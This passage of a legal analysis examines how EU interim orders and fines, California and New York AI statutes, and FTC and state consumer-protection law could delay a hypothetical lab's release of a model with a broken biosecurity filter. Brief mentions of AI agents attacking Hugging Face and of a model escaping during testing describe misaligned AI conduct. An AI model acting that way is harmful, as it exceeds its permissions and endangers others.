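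Finally, the Commission needs a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the AI Act. Identifying an infringement is difficult if the model has not been released.

### Infringements before a release

Lab A is the harder case. If its founder changes his mind and plans to start selling the model in Europe on 20 September, the Commission may be unable to block the release in advance. It can make an urgent order only against a "provider", and the Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, covers someone who develops a model "and places it on the market". On the strict reading, Lab A does not become a provider until it releases the model.

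The Commission can reasonably argue that "provider" must sometimes include a developer that is still preparing to sell, because Article 52 requires "the relevant provider" to give early notice of a large training run.

Even then, the official has to find something Lab A did wrong. Lab A never notified the Commission, but it would argue that it didn't have to while it had no plans for Europe. If it notifies the Commission promptly after changing its plans, the official may find no infringement, however dangerous the model is.

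Lab B already sells models in Europe, so it is a provider. It may also have infringed the Act in several ways before 20 September. Its March notice was arguably late, but a court would probably expect the infringement to be connected to the danger, and a late notice has little connection to a broken filter.

A false answer would help her more. If she asks Lab B in writing whether the filter works and the company falsely says yes, it has supplied incorrect information about the danger itself. If the company admits that the filter is broken, she has to rely on its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the Act's preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), such risks can arise throughout a model's life. The Commission considers that the duty to reduce them also applies throughout.

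Lab B would object that a recital about where risks arise does not create duties, and that unfinished work is not an infringement, since the lab could still repair the filter before the release. The official would point out that management has already decided to release the model without a working filter. She could argue that a company that decides to ignore a serious risk it knows about has not reduced that risk, which may be enough for a prima facie finding.

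Her case would be easier if an older Lab B model already on sale had the same broken filter, since the duties clearly apply to models on sale. The Commission could then act against the older model and treat the defect as evidence that Lab B's risk management had failed for both models.

### The legal basis for interim measures

Lab B could argue that the power to order interim measures is itself unlawful, because the AI Act contains no provision on such measures for models. The Commission wrote the power into an implementing regulation, a lower-ranking act that settles details the legislature left to the Commission. Under the EU treaties, such a regulation may not add to the law it implements.

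The Commission based the regulation on two mandates in the AI Act. Article 92(6) covers evaluations, and Article 101(6) requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order that keeps a model off the market is not a procedural safeguard, and Article 5(3) of the regulation allows such orders only before those proceedings open. Neither the regulation's article on subject matter nor its recitals mention interim measures.

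Comparable EU laws make the omission from the AI Act more conspicuous.

| Law | Where the power appears | Damage that must threaten | Time limit on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | Basic regulation | Serious and irreparable, to competition | Set in each order, renewable |
| Digital Markets Act | The act itself | Serious and irreparable, to users of the largest platforms | Set in each order, renewable |
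| Digital Services Act | The act itself | Serious, to users of the service | Set in each order, renewable |
| AI Act, for models | Only in the implementing regulation | Serious, to health, safety or another protected public interest | None stated |

The other three laws also allow the Commission to fine a company for disobeying an interim order, but Article 101 of the AI Act does not mention interim orders. If the urgent order is a separate power, Lab B might be able to ignore it and risk only a fine for the original infringement.

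The Commission could cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that a company might otherwise make the final decision pointless before the Commission could reach it. That reasoning fits a model release well. But the legislature has since written interim measures into all three of the other laws, so their omission from the AI Act looks more deliberate than it would have in 1980.

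The Commission would do better to start from Article 93. If that article already lets it request a restriction, it can present the urgent order as an early use of that power. Article 94 of the Act, printed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on product surveillance. Article 18 allows urgent measures without a prior hearing, on grounds that the Commission repeated almost word for word in Article 5(3). If the order is a measure under Article 93, the Commission can also fine Lab B for disobeying it.

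Relying on this argument means accepting the limits of Article 93, including the doubt about whether "restrict" covers a complete ban before release. Even so, Lab B seems to have the stronger case if the order doesn't rely on Article 93, so an official drafting it would be wise to cite both provisions and explain why no milder measure would work.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission* that the Commission was "drawing on precedents" when it drafted the regulation, which may explain how the power got into it. The Commission may have borrowed a clause that is normal in platform and competition law without a matching provision in the AI Act to support it. A committee of member-state representatives gave the regulation a favourable opinion, which shows political support but cannot supply a missing legal basis.

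The question received little attention in the public consultation of March and April 2026. Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called interim measures indispensable to credible product safety law but did not discuss whether the Commission had a mandate for them. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site, reported an early objection from the business association AI & Partners, but it concerned access to models. The association complained that developers could not contest the terms of access before they had to comply. Lab B could make a similar complaint about an urgent order that arrived without warning.

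### What an order leaves untouched

A ban under Article 5(3) would apply only to the EU market. The AI Act covers any developer that supplies a model in the Union, wherever it is based, but does not let the Commission forbid supply elsewhere. On 20 September, Lab B could release its model in the United States and comply fully with the order by refusing European accounts.

The ban would keep the model from ordinary European customers, but it would do much less to protect Europeans from a catastrophe. Someone in Texas could still ask the unfiltered model how to make a virus, and an outbreak there could spread to Europe. If Lab B published the weights, offering them for download in Europe would presumably breach the ban, but the ban would not apply to copies that other people posted.

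Lab B might delay the release everywhere. It would lose sales, but it would not have to explain to American customers why it was selling them a model that European officials considered too dangerous. The Commission can influence this commercial decision only indirectly.

The order would also have little effect on Lab B's own work. Article 5(3) gives keeping a model off the market only as an example of an interim measure, and Uuk notes that the list does not seem to be exhaustive. The Commission might therefore try to forbid the company's engineers in Paris from using the model, but it would first have to establish that the Act covers internal use. An order against a training run would be even harder to defend, because the Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. While the ban was in force, Lab B could give the unfiltered model to all its staff in California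 and have them use it to build the next one.

Lab A, if it stays in California, has no European release to forbid.

### Three weeks before the release

Suppose the tester had noticed the broken filter sooner and warned the AI Office on Monday 30 August, three weeks before the release. Under Article 18 of the product-surveillance regulation, the Commission must normally give Lab B at least ten working days to respond before it takes a measure. Such periods start on the next working day under the implementing regulation.

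If the official sends Lab B the proposed order on Friday 3 September, the ten working days run from Monday 6 September to Friday 17 September. The Commission could adopt the order that weekend, before the release on Monday 20 September. The official therefore has five days to gather her evidence. If she sends the proposed order one working day later, the hearing period runs into the day of the release.

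In those five days she could question the tester and demand documents, but she could hardly arrange a proper test of the model. She would also be giving Lab B two weeks' warning. If the company brought the release forward to 7 September, the Commission would have to get the model off the market when customers were already using it.

She can avoid both problems if the case is urgent enough to skip the hearing. On 31 August she could demand access to the model by 3 September, then have experts test the filter the following week and spend 13 to 17 September getting the order adopted. The Commission would then have to hear Lab B as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Lab B would complain that three weeks left enough time for a ten-day hearing. She could answer that she had no test results until 10 September, and that a full hearing starting then would have ended after the release.

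This schedule depends on Lab B granting access on time, which it might refuse for an unreleased model. The schedule also requires the Commission to decide much faster than it has in competition cases. In 2019, the Commission sent its objections to the chipmaker Broadcom in June and imposed interim measures in October. At that pace, it would issue an order against Lab B shortly before Christmas.

Even if the order came in time, it is unclear how long it could last. Article 5(3) sets no end date and does not settle whether an order survives once the Commission opens proceedings. If the order lapses at that point, the Commission has a reason to delay proceedings. If it survives, Lab B could be shut out of Europe for many months on a provisional finding. A careful Commission would set an end date itself, as the other EU laws require, and allow enough time to finish the tests.

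### Whether the Commission has used these powers

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used either power. No binding commitment, interim order or request for measures under Article 93 has become public.

An order to keep a model off the EU market could conceivably go unpublished. Uuk complained that the draft regulation had no rules on publishing evaluation results or summaries of enforcement decisions, and the final version has none either. But people would soon notice if a leading model were missing, and its developer would have little reason not to explain why.

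So far the powers have served as a threat. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Regnier publicly mentioned a recall, and Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to do this in connection with specific incidents. Such a threat may have some effect even if its legal basis is doubtful, because a company would have to risk its European launch to test that basis.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models instead of waiting for a major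 incident.

Blocking an American model could provoke a strong political backlash. After the Commission announced an 890 million euro fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. Google could keep selling its products in Europe after that fine, whereas a block would prevent Lab B from launching there at all.

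## Working out what the fines cost a developer

If no order comes in time, Lab B's managers can release the model on 20 September with the biology filter still broken and pay whatever fine follows. An official who can't forbid the release has to hope that the prospect of a fine will make the managers wait.

### The maximum fines

California and New York both cap fines at a few million dollars per violation. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* reprints California's penalty clause. In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

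Lab B took in $60 billion last year, or about $114,000 a minute. Lab A took in $200 million.

| Maximum | Lab B | Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million per violation | Nine minutes of revenue | Does not apply |
| New York: $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Nine minutes, then 26 minutes | Does not apply |
| New York: $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | Half a second of revenue for each day | Does not apply |
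| EU: 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1.8 billion, or eleven days of revenue | About $17 million, or a month of revenue, if the Act applies |

Lab A is too small for California's penalties and has no connection with New York. If it started selling its model in Europe, its maximum fine would be €15 million, because that is higher than 3% of its turnover ($6 million). A €15 million fine is nearly 9% of Lab A's revenue, so the EU fine could take almost three times as large a share of revenue from Lab A as from Lab B. For fines over AI systems, Article 99 sets the maximum for smaller companies at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, but Article 101, which covers model developers, has no such rule.

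Lab B could not shrink the fine by moving its model into a subsidiary with no revenue. *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, interprets turnover as that of the whole group. The Commission has also defined the company broadly under the Digital Services Act. When it fined the social network X, it treated X, its parent companies and Elon Musk as a single provider, according to Fabbri's *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026).

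Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, developers that refuse to hand over information or give testers access to a model face the same maximum fine as those that infringe the Act, 3% of turnover. Freshfields also describes a single maximum that covers refused information, but Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The 1% figure comes from Article 99(5), which covers false information given to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*).

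A lower maximum fine for refusing access would give a developer a reason to hide a dangerous model. Lab B would risk $600 million by keeping the testers out and $1.8 billion if it let them in and they found an infringement. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refusing access, though Lab B might still hope that the Commission could not prove the infringement without tests.

### When a fine deters

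A company that looks only at the money will obey a rule if the chance of a fine, multiplied by the size of the fine, is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a $50 parking fine costs a driver $5 on average, so parking illegally saves money if the car park charges $8.

Suppose Lab B needs two more weeks to repair the filter, and the new model will earn it $16 million a day after running costs. Waiting would cost Lab B $224 million. A $1 million penalty could not outweigh that loss, even if Lab B were certain to pay it, because the model would earn that much in an hour and a half. The maximum EU fine would outweigh the loss if Lab B thought it had more than about a 12% chance of paying.

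But the Commission might impose much less than the maximum. It has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of the developer's commitments, including those in the Code of Practice. If Lab B expected a fine of $180 million, a tenth of the maximum, the fine would cost it less than waiting, even if it were sure to be fined.

Article 101 also requires fines to be "dissuasive", so the Commission could argue that a fine should exceed what the company gained. That argument would be stronger if Article 101 listed financial benefits among the factors for setting a fine, as Article 99 does for fines over AI systems.

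The fine would also come late. Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to impose one. Each step in the investigation, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. Meanwhile, Lab B can invest the money. The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to outweigh the $224 million if the money earns 15% a year.

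| Lab B pays after | Cost of $1.8 billion in today's money | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | $1.8 billion | 12% |
| 2 years | $1.36 billion | 16% |
| 5 years | $0.89 billion | 25% |
| 10 years | $0.44 billion | 50% |

The table overstates the benefit of delay for a fast-growing company. If the "preceding financial year" is the year before the decision, as it is in EU competition law, the maximum fine rises with Lab B's revenue. If that revenue also grows by 15% a year, the rise cancels out the benefit of delay.

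But the gain from going ahead may be much larger than two weeks' earnings. If a rival is about to release a similar model, customers who can't get Lab B's may sign long contracts with the rival. Suppose Lab B would lose another $1 billion that way. The chance of the maximum fine would then have to be at least 68% to deter the release, even if Lab B had to pay immediately. If it paid after five years and its revenue had not grown, even a maximum fine that was certain to be imposed would be too small. The rival can make the same calculation, so the fine is less likely to deter either company.

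A penalty based on the cost of the model might have given California more influence. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If Lab B had spent $1 billion on computing, it would have risked at most $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, which is more than the cost of the two-week delay. Such a penalty could also hurt a company like Lab A, which has spent heavily on computing but has little revenue.

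An earlier version of SB 53 set a fixed maximum fine of $10 million, which the legislature cut to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Lab B would earn $10 million from the new model in 15 hours, so the higher maximum would hardly have deterred it either.

### Counting violations

The state penalties would be more serious if a single release could count as many violations. Neither state's penalty clause specifies how to count them. For the fines in either state to match Lab B's gain of $224 million, California's Attorney General would have to prove 224 violations, and New York's would have to prove 76.

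An attorney general might try to count each day as a separate violation. Two weeks without the filter could then cost Lab B up to $14 million in California and $40 million in New York. Counting each user as a separate violation would be absurd, since a million users would bring California's maximum to a trillion dollars.

Lab B would have a good argument against both methods. The amount of the fine depends on "the severity of the violation", which suggests that a long breach is one serious violation rather than many small ones. In New York, Lab B could add that the legislature wrote "for each day" into the rule on missing disclosure statements but not into the general penalty clause.

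Counting separate failures seems safer for the state. Suppose Lab B broke its promise about the filter, falsely claimed in its transparency report to have kept it, failed to report an incident, and omitted a required summary of risks. Those are four violations, with maximum fines totaling $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. The two totals combined are less than Lab B earns from the new model in a day. Lab B might also argue that a violation in New York is "subsequent" only after a court has found an earlier one, which would reduce the New York maximum to $4 million.

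### Reputation and the Digital Services Act fines

The law firm Steptoe warns in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* that developers that break SB 53 may lose goodwill among people who use AI, on top of any fine. A hospital may not want to buy from a company after a court finds that the company broke its own safety promises. Lab B will also have to deal with the same regulators over its next model, and they may be less willing to believe what the lab tells them.

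The Commission's first two fines under the Digital Services Act offer some evidence of what an AI Act fine might cost a developer. The Digital Services Act, like the AI Act, requires certain companies to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 after a two-year investigation. It objected to the misleading design of X's blue checkmark, its inadequate archive of advertisements, and its failure to give researchers access to public data, according to TRT World's *EU hits X with $140M fine, risking possible US backlash*. About seven months later, the Commission approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

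The Commission imposed the second fine, €200 million, on the online marketplace Temu in May 2026. It found that Temu had relied on general information about online retail to assess the risk of illegal products (The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*). In test purchases, many chargers failed basic safety tests and some baby toys could have suffocated a child. Temu called the fine "disproportionate" and said it concerned a 2024 assessment, not its current systems (TechRadar's *EU hits Temu with $232 million fine over sale of illegal products*).

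The fines seem to have made both companies promise changes. But Temu's plan, which the Commission accepted on 26 October, consists largely of further analysis, such as a new risk assessment and a study of whether its recommendations spread illegal goods (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026)). The Commission had opened proceedings almost exactly two years earlier, and Temu had kept selling throughout. Three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission was accusing Temu of further failures that could lead to a second fine, according to Radar Digital's *EU accuses Temu of failing to combat illegal products*. The new accusations may concern events before the plan, so they don't prove that the plan failed.

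It is much less clear that the fines damaged either company's reputation. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, complains that the Commission announced the X fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon and did not publish the decision. A US House committee eventually released it. When Alaphilippe's organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked why the Commission still had not published it, the Commission replied that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. Withholding decisions may be a sensible way to run investigations, but it makes it harder for customers to judge a company by the findings.

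Some customers may not accept the findings. Before the Commission announced its fine against X, US Vice President JD Vance described it as a punishment for X's refusal to censor. If Lab B's American customers saw an AI Act fine the same way, it might do the company little harm at home. But banks and governments that buy AI models probably care more about their supplier's safety record than most people care about checkmarks on a social network.

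The best evidence that fines deter companies is a case in which TikTok avoided one. The Commission accused TikTok in May 2025 of failing to provide a proper advertising archive, and TikTok escaped a penalty by promising to change it, TRT World reported. Henna Virkkunen said at the time, "if you comply with our rules, you don't get a fine". But improving an archive costs far less than postponing a major product. TikTok also made its promise after the accusation, whereas Lab B would have to change its mind before the release.

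Repeated dealings with a regulator may also encourage companies to take their risk assessments more seriously. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission has called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". A developer that expects similar scrutiny of every new model has a reason to test it properly the first time.

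If Temu does not carry out its plan, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments, which keep growing until the company complies. It may not be able to do this to Lab B. Article 101 mentions such payments in its rule on setting the amount, but the paragraph that empowers the Commission to impose penalties authorises only fines. Lab B could therefore pay a fine for the broken filter and keep selling the model until the Commission completed another case.

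Lab A's founder has even less reason to worry. He has no customers who might stop using the model, no outside shareholders who can overrule him, and no product that depends on the Commission's goodwill.

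## Using consumer protection law to block a launch

Consumer protection laws forbid dishonest and unfair business practices in every industry, and many allow a court to order a company to stop. They long predate the laws on frontier models and contain nothing about training runs or catastrophic risk. But Lab B has published a safety promise that it intends to break, so an official might treat the planned release as deceptive to the public and ask a judge to forbid it before 20 September.

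### Deception and unfairness in federal law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it without showing that a company broke any rule about AI.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading point is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was actually misled.

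Although Lab B has probably not yet broken SB 53 on 13 September, it may already be deceiving its customers. Breaking a promise made honestly is not in itself deceptive, but Lab B's management has already decided to release the model without the biology filter, and the promise is still on the company's website. A hospital that reads it on 15 September and signs a year's contract for the new model would be misled before the model is out.

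Lab B could end the deception by posting a notice that the new model will launch without the filter. Its customers would then know what they were buying, and the release could go ahead. The FTC often writes its final orders to cover more than the original deception, to prevent a repetition, but a judge hearing an urgent request to block the launch would still want to know why a correction was not enough.

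Unfairness fits the danger better. The Act defines an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Disclosing the danger does not necessarily make the practice fair, because people who catch a virus could not have avoided it by reading a warning on Lab B's website. The benefits also look smaller because the official wants only a two-week delay. Lab B can count the value of having the model two weeks sooner, but not the model's full value to its customers.

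### Acting before the violation

The FTC can use its own administrative procedure to order a company to stop a practice, but this often takes more than a year. In urgent cases it uses Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction if it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law the FTC enforces. After winning a preliminary injunction, the FTC has at most 20 days to start its administrative case.

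A federal appeals court examined those words in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019). The FTC accused the drugmaker ViroPharma of filing many baseless petitions with the Food and Drug Administration to delay a cheaper version of one of the company's antibiotics. The petitions had ended in 2012, and the FTC sued in 2017. The court held that the FTC had to point to a violation the company was committing or was about to commit, and that an old violation and a vague chance of another were not enough. It did not specify how close a future violation had to be.

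The appeals court that covers California took a somewhat looser approach in *FTC v. Evans Products* (1985), asking whether past violations were likely to recur. Lab B would have trouble under either approach because its management has chosen a date one week away and knows that the filter does not work.

*Shire* would be a bigger obstacle for an official who relies on a past incident. If a model escaped during a test in July and the company has since rebuilt its test environment, she would need evidence that the next test or release will also be unlawful. She would have the same problem with a training run that might produce a dangerous model in six months. Without knowing what the model will do, she could not say what violation the company is about to commit.

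The FTC regularly uses Section 13(b) to stop mergers before they happen, so an injunction against a future event would not be unusual. But companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, while officials study the deal. The FTC would learn of Lab B's plan only if someone told it. The safety tester could tell it, since SB 53 protects warnings to a federal authority. But the agency's lawyers would then have a week to check his account, persuade the commissioners to authorise a lawsuit, and find a judge.

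### The Californian and New York statutes

California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The word "unlawful" makes the statute unusually broad, because a breach of almost any other law can count. For example, a business that breaks a rule on food labels or wages can also be sued for unfair competition.

New York has two relevant statutes. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law allows the Attorney General to sue a business for repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. A single act counts as "repeated" if it affects more than one person. Section 349 of the General Business Law used to cover only deceptive practices. An amendment signed in December 2025 and in force since February 2026 added unfair and abusive practices, which only the Attorney General can pursue. The amendment's definition of "unfair" closely follows the federal one.

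| Statute | Conduct it covers | How it treats future conduct |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 13(b) | Breach of any law the FTC enforces | Covers a company that "is about to violate" the law |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices | Covers a person who "proposes to engage" in them |
| New York General Business Law, Section 349 | Deceptive, unfair or abusive practices | Covers a person who "is about to engage" in them |
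| New York Executive Law, Section 63(12) | Repeated or persistent fraud or illegality | Allows a court to stop the "continuance" of the conduct |

Section 63(12) is the weakest of these before a launch, because it usually applies only after the conduct has begun. The Attorney General could use it against the misleading promise on Lab B's website, but Section 349 would be a better way to challenge the release itself. Under that section, the company normally has five business days after receiving a notice to explain why she should not sue. If Lab B received the notice on Monday 13 September, it would have until the day of the launch. She can skip the notice if she needs a preliminary order and finds that notice would not be in the public interest.

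### Turning a safety promise into an injunction

The best argument for stopping Lab B combines SB 53 with California's Unfair Competition Law. If Lab B releases the model without the promised filter, it will break its duty under SB 53 to follow its safety framework, and that breach is also an unlawful business practice. Because Lab B "proposes to engage" in this practice on 20 September, a court can forbid it now.

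The Unfair Competition Law provides for injunctions and covers planned breaches, while SB 53's penalty clause does neither.

Consumer protection law might help even against Lab A, which is too small for SB 53's penalties. If Lab A concealed a critical safety incident, the Attorney General could instead try to sue it for an unlawful practice and ask the court to order it to file the incident report. Such an order would not stop Lab A from using its model.

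Lab B's lawyers would first object that the legislature gave SB 53 one remedy, a civil penalty, and that a judge should not add another. This objection seems unlikely to succeed, because SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, and the Unfair Competition Law's remedies add to those in other statutes unless a law expressly provides otherwise. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over violations of a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that statute itself.

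The objection would be stronger against plaintiffs other than the Attorney General. District attorneys can bring unfair competition suits, and so can private parties who have lost money or property. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty, so Lab B could plausibly argue that the legislature wanted one official to decide when to enforce the act.

It would also be stronger in New York, where the legislature passed a RAISE Act with an injunction clause and then repealed it. The state's Attorney General should probably base her case on deception, which does not depend on the RAISE Act.

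Even in California, an injunction based on SB 53 would last only as long as the promise it enforces. If Lab B publishes a revised framework that omits the filter and explains why, it can argue that the release no longer breaks a promise. The Attorney General could then question whether the stated reasons were honest, but could not rely on a promise that Lab B had openly withdrawn. However, Lab B would have to announce the withdrawal a few days before a major launch, and some managers would rather repair the filter.

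### Whether Lab B's promise misled anyone

An official who alleges deception instead has a different problem, because hardly anyone reads a safety framework. A student who uses Lab B's chatbot for essays has probably never heard of the biology filter and would not cancel a subscription because the filter was broken. Lab B could also argue that the framework is a document the state forced it to publish, not an advertisement.

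The official can reasonably answer that the FTC presumes express claims and claims about safety are material. The FTC has also long treated false statements in privacy policies as deceptive, although few people read those either. Buyers at a bank or hospital may read the framework closely, and journalists may repeat its promises to people who don't.

A statement can also support a suit without appearing in an ordinary advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed an unfair competition suit over Nike's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, some of which were in press releases and letters. Lab B could object that Nike chose to make its statements, whereas SB 53 requires Lab B to publish a framework. But SB 53 doesn't dictate what the company promises in the framework, and the objection would be hard to maintain if Lab B's sales staff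 sent it to customers.

Materiality is still hard to establish. The model would work just as well for most customers without the filter, and some researchers might find it more useful. Most of the people in danger never considered buying the model, so they were not misled about it.

### Whether a catastrophe is a consumer injury

An unfairness claim does not require anyone to have read the lab's statements, but it does require an injury to "consumers". If that word covered only Lab B's paying customers, it would exclude the people most at risk from a virus.

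Courts have read it more broadly. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a company's website let users create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used it to take money from people who had never visited the site. The appeals court that covers California held that the company had caused the injury by providing the tool, even though others had committed the fraud.

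A model that helps someone make a virus looks like a more dangerous version of the website in *Neovi*. But Lab B would point out that the fraud in that case had already happened many times, while nobody has yet used its model to make a virus. So the official would have to prove that the injury is "likely".

Suppose experts estimate that two weeks without the filter would create a one-in-500 chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. The hardest part of her case is that the outbreak is very unlikely, even though the expected toll of 200 deaths is substantial.

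The FTC argued in 2016 that a small chance of a large injury can be enough, in a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' data. A federal appeals court disagreed when it suspended the FTC's order later that year, reasoning that "likely" does not include something with a low likelihood. Lab B would certainly cite that ruling, but it was provisional, and the court relied on a different ground when it set the order aside in 2018.

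Congress chose the word "likely", which weakens any argument the official could make that an unusually grave danger should need less probability, even though that would be sensible policy. She would have a stronger case against a smaller but more probable danger, such as a model that gives criminals working tools to break into bank accounts. Consumer law may therefore be more useful against ordinary fraud than against the catastrophes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act were written for.

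### Orders against AI products

The FTC has forced companies to give up AI systems, though usually after they had been in use for years. In 2021 it accused the photo app maker Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and the deletion of their photos. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete any algorithms it had built from data collected unlawfully from children.

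In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters, leading staff to follow or search them. Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban prevented a return to it.

All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose the same terms on a company that contested the case. The deletion orders also depended on how the companies had obtained their data. If Lab B trained its model lawfully, the official could not rely on those orders to demand that the model be deleted just because it is dangerous.

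An existing order could still help the FTC act against a later launch. The FTC generally cannot seek a civil penalty for a first breach of Section 5, but it can seek more than $50,000 per violation from a company that breaks an FTC order. If Lab B had already agreed to an FTC order not to misrepresent its safeguards, the misleading promise about the filter could expose it to these penalties.

Neither power would matter if the FTC's leadership rejected the legal theory behind the case. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of providing a tool that could produce fake customer reviews in bulk. Rytr agreed to an order that it stop offering the review feature. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation of Section 5 and that the order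 burdened AI innovation.

That reversal makes it harder for an official worried about Lab B to bring a case. Her complaint, like the one against Rytr, would rest largely on what users might do with the product. She could argue that a virus is much worse than a fake restaurant review, and that Lab B, unlike Rytr, broke a specific promise. But she would need the votes of commissioners who may think her complaint repeats the mistake made in the Rytr case.

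State officials can act without the FTC. In January 2026, California's Attorney General sent xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, a letter demanding that it immediately stop the creation of sexualised images of children and of people who had not consented. He cited the state's Unfair Competition Law, among other laws. Such a letter is not a court order, so ignoring it is not itself illegal, though the conduct it targets may be.

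Virginia and Oregon went to court on 23 November under their own consumer laws. HeadTopics' *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot harmed consumers, AGs argue* reports Virginia's allegations that Musk's companies misrepresented their safeguards and that users could still make sexual images with Grok through a separate app and website after the changes announced in January. The state wants a judge to forbid further violations. Virginia is applying the broken-promise argument to a product already in use, so it can point to actual images and victims, whereas Lab B's critics could only predict harm.

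### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

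Two weeks later the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for evidence (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators can use the marketing and incident records to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reported later in October that the FTC had also demanded testimony from executives at Anthropic and several unnamed companies.

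These demands give federal investigators investigative powers close to those of the EU's AI Office, without the need for an AI statute. Investigators cannot use the demands to test a model, but they can read the results of the company's own tests and question the people who ran them.

Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that when the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations or what it might do about them. It does not appear to have sued either company by early December. According to The News International, Ferguson had suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks. That would extend liability to unreleased models, but only for harm that has already happened. Under *Shire*, the FTC would need more than past harm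 to get an injunction against the next model.

How far the FTC wants to go is also uncertain. Ferguson sits on a White House AI task force that seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. By contrast, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that officials could use vague powers to punish companies for lawful speech. It points out that the FTC also intends to treat ideological bias in AI as a possible deception under Section 5. The generality that makes Section 5 useful against Lab B could also let a future commission use it against a model whose answers it disliked.

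### State lawsuits to stop development

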